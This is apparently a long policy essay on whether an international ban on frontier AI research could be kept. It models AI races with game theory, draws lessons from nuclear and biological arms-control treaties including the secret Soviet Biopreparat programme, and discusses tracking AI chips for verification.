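Better detection also protects a state that complies, because it may catch its rival cheating and race too, getting 2 instead of 0. If the rival complies with probability p and each side has the same chance d of catching the other cheating, complying is worth 4p + 2d(1 − p) and cheating is worth p[2d + T(1 − d)] + 2(1 − p). The next table shows how sure a state must be that its rival will comply before complying becomes the better choice.

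| Chance of catching a cheat | Prize of 3 | Prize of 5 | Prize of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 50% | 40% | 67% | Impossible |
| 80% | 18% | 22% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% | 15% |

With a prize of 5, a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat is enough to make the prisoner's dilemma no harder to escape than the original stag hunt. Real inspectors may not be able to achieve this. The relevant figure is the chance of catching the project at any time before it succeeds, so slower projects are riskier for the cheat. A five-year programme with a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year has a 67 per cent chance of discovery overall.

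The calculation also assumes that a state can catch up after it discovers the cheating. If it finds out late, it may get much less than 2 by racing. The calculation further assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. A false alarm could end a treaty that both sides were keeping.

Jervis thinks inspection can help because it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later ones, even though it cannot guarantee that the other side will stay peaceful. Splitting one large commitment into many small ones also helps, because each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking more, and loses little if it has not. But leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that trusts its rival's present government may still worry about a future one.

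### When does a race become a stag hunt?

Recent models replace the made-up payoffs with assumptions about the technology. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either hurries, both pay a cost c. Let x be the chance that a country keeping to the baseline wins against one that hurries. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

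(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Restraint can be stable only if the shared harm from hurrying exceeds what a country gains by hurrying while its rival does not. If hurrying raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, that gain is 30 per cent of the difference in value between first and second place. Even when the harm exceeds the gain, a race is also a stable outcome, because each country will hurry if it expects the other to.

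*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a simpler threshold. Winning and disaster are both compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If disaster is R times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + R). That is 10 per cent if R is 9, and 1 per cent if R is 99. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival, although a worse loss raises the amount of trust a state needs, as the example with −10 showed.

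Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add differences in ability and uncertainty about who will win. They assume that a winner who races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and that a winner who takes full precautions has none. Suppose two evenly matched states face a contest in which the winner takes everything and small advantages usually decide the result. Their formulas then give three ranges:

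- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it expects the other to.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

When rivals are unequal, the leader may pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, although they think current conditions still mostly favour racing. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, but anyone can rerun the formulas with other assumptions.

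Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar three-way result for companies that can speed up or stop at any moment. Disaster becomes possible when the best model gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and the danger grows as the gap widens. At low risk the companies race, at high risk they hold back, and in between either outcome can last. If the risk is instead constant past the safe limit, racing leaves both companies worse off than staying within it only when the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the yearly profit growth they would give up. That condition is hard for fast-growing companies to meet, though the model counts only their lost profits and not the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

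All of this supports an agreed slowdown more than a research ban. In the RAND model, one country always builds AGI in the end. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win, and more safely. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep improving their models as fast as safety allows. A ban lasting decades would require each power to give up the prize for much longer, although the MIRI draft would at least allow research to resume if the alignment problem were solved.

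An older article, *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues that both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of why states fail to cooperate. The models are most useful for showing which beliefs would make a halt stable, but they cannot show whether governments hold those beliefs.

### Is it safer to know how close a rival is?

Inspectors looking for violations would probably also learn how advanced each side was. In some models that knowledge makes a race more dangerous.

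*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The team with the best combination of skill and speed always wins, and its precautions determine the chance of disaster. "Enmity" measures how much each team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't mind at all to 1 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

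These figures assume that a team could gain as much by dropping every precaution as it could from the largest possible advantage in skill. With two teams, maximum enmity and no knowledge of anyone's skill, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. But if two teams with maximum enmity know exactly how skilled each of them is, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because teams that discover they are close take fewer precautions.

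*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races that the best performer does not always win. In these races, shared knowledge also reduces competition between rivals who learn that they are far apart. On balance, a race in which all states know one another's capabilities is less dangerous than one in which each knows only its own, unless small leads are very likely to decide the outcome. The American atomic bomb project shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can drive a race. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

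Neither model is a reason to reject verification, because detecting cheating is different from learning who is ahead. But the models do suggest that inspections are riskiest when the two powers are nearly level and believe that a small lead would be decisive. If inspectors then reported that a rival was close, either government might break the treaty to gain that lead first. Ideally, inspections would confirm that research had stopped while revealing little about either side's research ability.

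Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that hide new capabilities until release. The longer a company hides them, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder mutual restraint becomes. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines firms that would each stop if, and only if, the other did. When they cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will quit first.

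States usually cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, because one that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. That threat is weaker if cheating successfully once could end the contest. Abraham and colleagues model a series of rounds, any of which could bring AGI. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the current round and countries gain more from careful progress than from haste before AGI arrives. This suggests that an agreement would be easier to keep while superintelligence still seemed distant, although governments would then see less need to make one.

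### Does shared danger remove the prize?

The strongest supporters of a ban deny that a power would gain anything by continuing alone. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so building one would kill the builder along with everyone else. They conclude that a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat and would want to help enforce the treaty. They point out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them, because its leaders don't want to die. Miotti's claim that no country has an interest in such a system rests on the same reasoning.

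In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a more modest argument, which does not depend on doom being certain. They start from two beliefs of people who want to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. A rival that saw such a project nearing success might then attack it, even at the risk of war. A decisive lead would also require the technology to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Whoever controlled it would gain enormous power over their own country. They conclude that states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and that even quite imperfect verification could support a treaty.

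The argument would persuade governments that shared these beliefs, but a treaty has to work for governments as they are, and some might think differently.

One government might doubt the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might be reckless enough to try if it had a 95 per cent chance of gaining great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. By the LessWrong threshold, a 5 per cent risk deters a leader only if he considers disaster more than 19 times as bad as victory is good. Most people would probably say extinction is far worse than that. But a leader who puts the risk at one in a thousand would be deterred only if he considered disaster more than 999 times as bad. A commenter on the post adds that individual rulers might value victory unusually highly, because superintelligence could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost for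 ever.

Another government might accept that superintelligence is dangerous but expect to control its own. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how this could undermine a halt. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which would destroy humanity. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it regards as equally bad. The United States would then go ahead. Inspections could reverse this choice only if they brought the perceived chance of a successful Chinese project below 10 per cent.

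Each side may also think that its own engineers are more careful than the other's, which makes its own project look safer and the rival's look worse. *The Manhattan Trap* describes other dangers that might still restrain such a government. Its rival might launch a preventive attack however careful the engineers are. The concentration of power at home is a weaker deterrent, since a ruler who already faces few checks might welcome it.

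A third government might fear its rival's victory more than the disaster itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a highly capable AI under a rival's control would threaten a state's survival, just as an uncontrolled one would. A government could even prefer a gamble with extinction to life under an enemy. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, recalling the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success, but leave them out of their model. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise assume that losing is never worse than disaster, so neither model covers a government that would prefer disaster to defeat.

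Fear of a rival's victory mainly raises the standard of proof that the rival has stopped. It is not by itself a reason to cheat if the rival really has. In the example with a prize of 3 and −10 for halting alone, a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat lowers the trust a government needs in its rival from 92 to 39 per cent. Without the extra fear, the same inspections would lower it to 10 per cent. A frightened government might therefore support a ban in principle but reject any text whose inspections it thought too weak.

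A state could also break a research ban without trying to build superintelligence, since the ban would cover weaker systems too. A state that secretly trained a somewhat better hacking model could keep the advantage to itself while adding little to the danger of human extinction. The shared danger would therefore give it little reason to hold back, and rival governments could still face a prisoner's dilemma over this kind of cheating even if both feared superintelligence. Because the gain would be smaller, a modest chance of getting caught might be enough to deter it, although a smaller project would also be easier to hide.

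## How did earlier arms treaties handle research and secret cheating?

Arms negotiators have worried about hidden programmes and treaty violations since the first atomic bombs. Their treaties differ in what they forbid, whether they cover research and how each side checks on the other. None closely matches a ban on AI research, but several ran into the problems such a ban would face.

### The Baruch Plan

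In 1946 the United States proposed something fairly close to a ban on atomic weapons research. Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic work dangerous to world security and license the rest. Only the Authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives. The plan grew out of earlier American ideas for preventing secret research and surprise attacks, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

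Giving dangerous work to the Authority alone would have made inspection simpler. Any dangerous plant run by anyone else would have been a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have had to work out what it was really for. The MIRI draft treats chips in much the same way, since a cluster above the limit and outside a declared facility breaks the rules whatever it is computing.

The two plans differ over research. Baruch wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic science so that its staff would recognise misuse. The MIRI draft would stop most frontier AI work for everybody, so a covert programme that made progress might be using methods the treaty's inspectors had never seen.

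The great powers disagreed over the order in which disarmament and controls would happen. Under Baruch's terms, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after a system of control was working and punishments were in place. One of the Authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so foreigners would have searched Soviet territory while the United States still had its bombs and most of the knowledge of how to make them. The United States had only about nine bombs at the time, and it exploded two of them in tests at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech.

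Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a counterproposal that put disarmament before international control. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Moscow was demanding that America disarm before the Authority existed, and knew that Washington would refuse. Each government wanted the other to act first in return for a promise, the Americans by giving up their bombs and the Soviets by opening their country.

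The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a better timetable. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, and the Soviet Union was already building a bomb, which it tested in 1949. Soviet records in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

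AI is an easier case in one respect. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so no state would have to destroy a finished weapon while its rival might still be building one. The United States and China could stop their large training runs on the same day, but one of them would still have to let inspectors into its data centres before it could be sure the other was complying.

### Test bans

After the Baruch Plan failed, negotiators had more success limiting nuclear tests, which they could detect from a distance. A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive dust that aircraft can collect far downwind, and an underground one sends tremors through rock for thousands of kilometres. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It let underground tests continue because seismologists could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. On-site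 inspections could have settled doubtful cases, but the Americans wanted at least seven a year and the Soviets offered no more than three.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not restrict weapons design. Laboratories moved their tests underground, which the treaty allowed, and both the United States and the Soviet Union conducted most of their nuclear tests after signing it.

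A later agreement shows how a numerical limit can lead to false accusations. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists had to estimate each explosion's size from the strength of its shock waves. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. But the rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock under Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, which helped improve the estimates.

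A compute threshold could cause the same kind of dispute. Inspectors might have to estimate the size of a training run from electricity use or incomplete chip records. Errors in those estimates could make a state just under the limit look guilty, or allow a state somewhat over it to blame the measurements.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its network of more than 300 monitoring stations detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty still allows design work, and the nuclear powers study their weapons with supercomputers and with experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

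Test bans slow research indirectly, because a general is unlikely to rely in war on a complicated new bomb that has never been tested. They do less to stop simple designs. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design.

A large training run, like a nuclear test, is an expensive step between an idea and a working system, but it is much harder to detect. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one running a permitted model for millions of customers. Prompt detection also matters more. After a successful nuclear test, engineers must still build the weapons, whereas a successful training run produces the model itself, which its owner can copy in minutes. Inspectors who discovered a violation a month later might not be able to undo it.

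### The quarrel over missile defence research

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each power feared that a rival with good defences could strike first and then stop the weakened retaliation. The treaty allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptor missiles per site. As Lamberth and Scharre note, the parties used their own intelligence to check compliance. Diplomats call this kind of monitoring "national technical means", and it relied mainly on spy satellites.

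The treaty went further for defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, forbidding each side to "develop, test or deploy" them. It did not mention research. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Senate in 1972 that "development" began when a prototype left the laboratory for field tests. The ban started there partly because neither side could see inside the other's laboratories.

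This line came into dispute after 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that included lasers and other weapons in space. In October 1985 his administration adopted the "broad interpretation" of the treaty, under which the limits on development and testing covered only the kinds of technology known in 1972. On this reading, the United States could develop and test a space laser as long as it did not deploy one. The argument relied on a statement attached to the treaty about future systems "based on other physical principles". Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the negotiating record and rejected the broad interpretation, and Congress used its control of the budget to keep SDI tests within the older one.

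The dispute helped prevent a much larger deal. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their ballistic missiles and perhaps all their nuclear weapons. Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted it in 1983. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in 1989, and the Soviets dismantled the radar. The United States left the treaty lawfully in 2002 so that it could build defences the treaty prohibited.

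An AI treaty would need to define its terms better than the ABM Treaty did. The MIRI draft restricts research that would "significantly" improve general-purpose models, and governments could argue over that word for years. But it gives the decision to an international technical body, whereas the ABM Treaty left the two governments to settle such disputes themselves. The harder problem is that AI has no clear equivalent of a prototype leaving the laboratory. Developers train and test a model in the same data centre, so a rule that exempted laboratory work would also exempt the dangerous work.

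### Why states gave up biological weapons

Critics of a research ban have more reason to cite the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) than any other arms treaty. It outlawed a whole class of weapons whose underlying science had both civilian and military uses, and one of its great-power sponsors cheated on an enormous scale.

The United States renounced biological weapons before any treaty required it to. In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the country would destroy its stocks and confine itself to defensive research. Leitenberg (1996) points out in *Biological Weapons Arms Control* that this reversed the usual order, in which states negotiate first and disarm later. The sacrifice seemed small because germs take days to work, depend on the weather and may infect the army that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American officials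 also did not want to advertise a cheap method of mass killing to poorer countries.

Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which were a harder problem. On 5 August 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union presented separate but identical drafts, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it applied the same rule to every member.

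The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Leitenberg notes that Moscow would not consider on-site verification before the later 1980s. A state that suspected cheating could consult the others or complain to the Security Council, where the suspect might have a veto. Washington accepted this because it thought it was giving up very little. The convention therefore shows only how a ban without inspections fared.

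### What Article I leaves out

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each state undertakes never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban also covers weapons and equipment for using them in war. The same anthrax culture can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on whether it is kept for vaccine work or for weapons.

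Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research, though it nearly did. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* attributes the omission to the American and Soviet diplomats who drafted the final text. The British draft of July 1969 would have required states "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the banned weapons. An earlier British working paper proposed opening suspicious work to international investigation and, as far as security and trade secrets allowed, to public scrutiny.

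The superpowers' text let each country study whatever it liked and call the work defensive. Nixon's own decision allowed research into the offensive properties of germs where this was necessary for planning a defence. Such work is needed because nobody can design a vaccine or a mask against a weapon without knowing how it behaves, but the same experiments could be the first step towards building the weapon. American officials later went further and held that some testing of weapons was also permissible for defensive purposes.

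Experts who tried to separate offensive from defensive research kept relying on intent. A Pentagon official who administered the biodefence programme under Reagan replied to one critic that a better definition would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write. It is easier to tell a weapons plant from a legitimate one. In 1993 an American military intelligence centre listed forty features, such as waste treatment and air pressure, that tend to differ between the two.

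Some scholars have proposed restoring the British wording. The lecture notes in the University of Bradford's *Development of the BTWC* (2024) quote the historian Nicholas Sims, who suggested that a review conference could declare that research aimed at production is forbidden. Sims accepted that it would still be unclear when research crossed the threshold, but thought the change would put the burden of proof on the researcher.

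A ban on AI research would avoid part of this difficulty, because inspectors would ask whether work made general-purpose models more capable, regardless of the researcher's motives. But safety research would raise the same problem. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model more useful, and a team studying a dangerous ability may have to produce it first. If the treaty allowed such work, a state could use it as cover for banned research.

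### How Biopreparat grew

The Soviet Union decided to expand its biological weapons programme at about the time it was negotiating the ban. The programme dated from the 1920s but was small and unproductive by the late 1960s. Many generals preferred nuclear weapons. Soviet biology had also suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics.

Genetic engineering changed Soviet thinking about biological weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov saw that Soviet biology was falling behind the West and concluded that only the military would pay to rescue it. He is supposed to have said that nobody in the Central Committee would fund ten new drugs: "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support."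 The quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists widely agreed that he was the driving force. A secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as an ordinary civilian organisation.

Governments' views of a technology's military value can change quickly, and a treaty may not settle them for good. In 1969 American officials judged biological weapons to be of little use, but within about two years Soviet officials had come to see the same field as a source of surprise weapons that no enemy could defend against. A ban on AI research would have to last for decades, and a new method could revive the temptation to cheat at any time.

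Soviet planners also distrusted the Americans. The KGB told weapons scientists in mandatory briefings that the United States was still working on biological weapons. A Soviet delegation visited former American weapons buildings in 1972, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a 900-page book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes a covert American campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied that the United States had a secret programme. The book calls the campaign "a horrendous mistake". False beliefs about American work may have led to a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

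Without verification, the West could not confirm that the Soviet Union was cheating, and many Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had stopped. Inspections might not have convinced everyone. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the truth about the American programme, but their agencies habitually exaggerated foreign threats to win money for weapons.

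According to Leitenberg, most of the institutes that broke the convention opened only after 1972. The finished system had five military sites and nearly fifty other research institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some operated under cover of the health and agriculture ministries. Wright (2001) reported in *Vladimir Pasechnik* that Biopreparat alone employed several thousand scientists and technicians, and later estimates for the whole programme run to tens of thousands of people. Its staff worked on antibiotic-resistant plague and on hybrids of bacteria and viruses. A factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was ready to make anthrax by the ton.

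The ban probably made the programme harder to uncover. Zilinskas reports that it was classified more highly than even nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Very few civilian officials or military officers had the necessary clearance.

### How the secret came out

The programme's worst accident gave the West a strong clue but not proof. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, according to the National Security Archive. A military biological facility lay just upwind of the affected district. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which some respected Western scientists found plausible, and the dispute continued until after the Soviet Union collapsed. The US government formally listed the Soviet Union as a violator from 1984, but its intelligence was thin.

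The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the network and its genetically engineered germs. A second senior scientist defected in 1992 and described much of the rest.

The American and British governments responded slowly and privately to convincing evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) shows that President George H. W. Bush did not raise the matter when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. The future of Germany seemed more pressing, and Gorbachev's position at home was weak. The American and British ambassadors delivered a confidential protest in May 1990. A few days later the US secretary of state, James Baker, handed Shevardnadze a paper on the programme in a limousine. In August Shevardnadze told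 Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Less than a year earlier he had admitted to the illegal radar, but he could hardly have denied it because American satellites had photographed it.

Soviet officials were also deceiving one another. The Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Gorbachev an account of the programme so selective that Hoffman counts him among those who were lied to. When the foreign ministry suggested a little more openness, the defence minister objected that it would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before. A leader could therefore sign an AI treaty in good faith while their own government violated it.

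British and American experts visited some of the institutes in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, conceded in January 1992 that there had been "a lag in implementing" the convention, and in April he banned the work. The general he put in charge of closing the programme had been deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed on mutual visits, but by May 1996 no Western visitor had seen the military sites, which remain closed. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has gone back to saying that there never was an offensive programme.

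Seventeen years passed between the signing of the convention and Pasechnik's defection. One exposure in seventeen years suggests a chance of very roughly 6 per cent a year. At that rate, a five-year AI programme would have about a one-in-four chance of being exposed before it finished. That is less than the one-third needed to deter a cheat in the earlier example with a prize of 5. This estimate rests on only one case, and a closed police state was an unusually good place to keep a secret. A covert AI programme today would also need thousands of advanced chips, whereas the Soviet institutes could grow their raw material in a flask.

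But the number of people involved is less reassuring than it might seem. The MIRI draft relies on the small number of people with the skills for forbidden AI research. The Soviet programme employed about as many people, and none of its senior staff defected for seventeen years.

Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention have failed. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Dando and Whitby (2025) think that an effective convention will probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but they see little prospect of them soon. In the meantime, accusations go unresolved. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violations, and the other members could not agree on whether the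 charges had merit (Arms Control Law, *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research*, 2022).

### Iraq and the opposite mistake

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because they wrongly believed it was hiding chemical, biological and perhaps nuclear weapons programmes. They made this mistake partly because real programmes had gone undetected in the past.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, including the laboratories that served them. Inspectors soon found a nuclear programme much larger than Western agencies had suspected. Until 1995, Iraq denied having made biological weapons. It confessed in stages, after inspectors traced unexplained imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria and after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan.

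By then Iraq no longer had most of its forbidden weapons. It had secretly destroyed them in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not prove they were gone. Saddam also seems to have wanted Iran to remain unsure whether Iraq still had them. Western analysts saw the gaps in Iraq's accounts, remembered its earlier lies and concluded that it was lying again. Some of the most vivid evidence came from an Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile germ laboratories and later admitted he had made them up. Governments had no simple way to tell an informant like him from one like the defector who had told the truth about Biopreparat.

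How sure analysts are that a state is cheating depends heavily on how suspicious they were before they saw the evidence. Suppose an intelligence service flags 90 per cent of real covert programmes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of innocent states. If one suspect in ten is cheating, only half of the service's accusations will be correct. But if analysts start by thinking a state is as likely as not to be cheating, a flag will leave them 90 per cent sure. Iraq's record had already made analysts very suspicious.

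Inspectors in Iraq came closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies did. They returned in November 2002, made more than 700 visits and reported no evidence of a revived weapons programme, though they still had questions about old stocks. The United States and Britain invaded anyway. American search teams later found only old, degraded munitions.

Deleted AI models could cause similar trouble. A government that had secretly trained a forbidden model could later change its mind and erase the weights, but would struggle to prove that no copy remained. It might also think admitting to the model was more dangerous than saying nothing. Great powers could not invade one another as the United States invaded Iraq, so a false alarm among them would probably end the treaty and restart the race.

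Governments can also easily make false charges. In 2002 an American official accused Cuba of having a limited offensive biological weapons effort but offered no evidence. Two years later the official conceded that the intelligence was problematic but still called Cuba a threat.

### Is there a pattern?

| Case | What it forbade | Was research covered? | Main method of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
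| Baruch Plan, 1946 | National control of dangerous atomic work | Yes, on explosives | International ownership and inspection | Never adopted |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in air, space and water | No | Air sampling, satellites | Tests moved underground |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Most missile defences | Not in the laboratory | Satellites | One clear Soviet violation; US left in 2002 |
| BWC, 1972 | Developing, making and keeping biological weapons | Not mentioned | None | Vast Soviet programme |
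| Iraq, 1991 | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Intrusive inspections | Iraq disarmed, but others did not believe it |

Great powers have usually agreed to limit testing, production or deployment, but not research. The table shows two exceptions: the Baruch Plan, which never took effect, and the terms imposed on Iraq by the victors of a war. The Allies had likewise restricted scientific research in occupied Germany after 1945. No great power accepted a binding limit on its own weapons research in any of these cases.

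Article I of both the biological and chemical weapons conventions begins with development, not research. Supporters of a ban sometimes still claim the conventions as precedents. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the MIRI treaty, cites them as evidence that the world already forbids some kinds of research. The talk also mentions the American Atomic Energy Act, under which some nuclear ideas are secret from the moment anyone has them. That law controls what scientists may publish, but the government meant it to protect weapons research, not to end it. Scher acknowledges that verifying a halt to research looks hard and calls it one of the plan's weak points. The plan's limits on chips and training runs have much better precedents, because they resemble limits on fissile material and explosions.

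States tend to keep the weapons they value, as Lamberth and Scharre argue, but it is less certain that they give up only those they consider useless. It also matters whether they have a substitute. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear case in which major powers had held back a powerful military technology without a ready substitute.

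The availability of a substitute explains cases that a weapon's usefulness alone does not. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 modern, effective missiles and let inspectors watch, but both kept other nuclear weapons that could hit many of the same targets. In 1963 they could give up atmospheric tests because they could test underground. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable when the two sides limited them by treaty in 1972, and that treaty came under pressure once an American president thought better defences might be possible.

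General-purpose AI has no obvious substitute now. Narrow systems and existing models might be enough for drones and image analysis, but they would be poor substitutes in cyber operations.

A few cases cannot establish a general rule, and the reasoning may be circular, because it is easy to call a weapon useless after states have abandoned it. The economic stakes also differ. Scher compares the market for ozone-depleting chemicals, worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to phase them out, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. The comparison is loose because one figure measures sales and the other a company's value, but a ban on AI research would clearly face a much richer industry.

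Scher's most hopeful point is that superintelligence might destroy whoever built it, unlike a nuclear arsenal that stays in its silos. Biological weapons are the closest precedent, because a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. That risk helped persuade the Americans that such weapons were not worth having. The Soviets treated it as an engineering problem. They had vaccinated almost their whole population against smallpox, and Zilinskas suggests that a less contagious germ would have made sense for a war with neighbouring China. A government that trusted its own safeguards could likewise treat the danger of superintelligence as an engineering problem.

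## Could a secret AI research programme be found?

A state that broke a research ban in secret would need chips, electricity, skilled people and new ideas. Chips and electricity leave physical traces and people may talk, but an idea leaves almost nothing for an inspector to find. Verification therefore involves three tasks: finding chips that a state has hidden, checking what its declared chips are doing, and finding forbidden research. Inspectors could succeed at one and fail at the others. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, for example, but not what its computers are running or whether someone has thought of a better way to train AI models.

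### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest part of the problem because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips.

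Inspectors could do the tracking that the MIRI draft requires by registering each chip as it leaves the production line and following it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this would work now and for some years to come, because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build.

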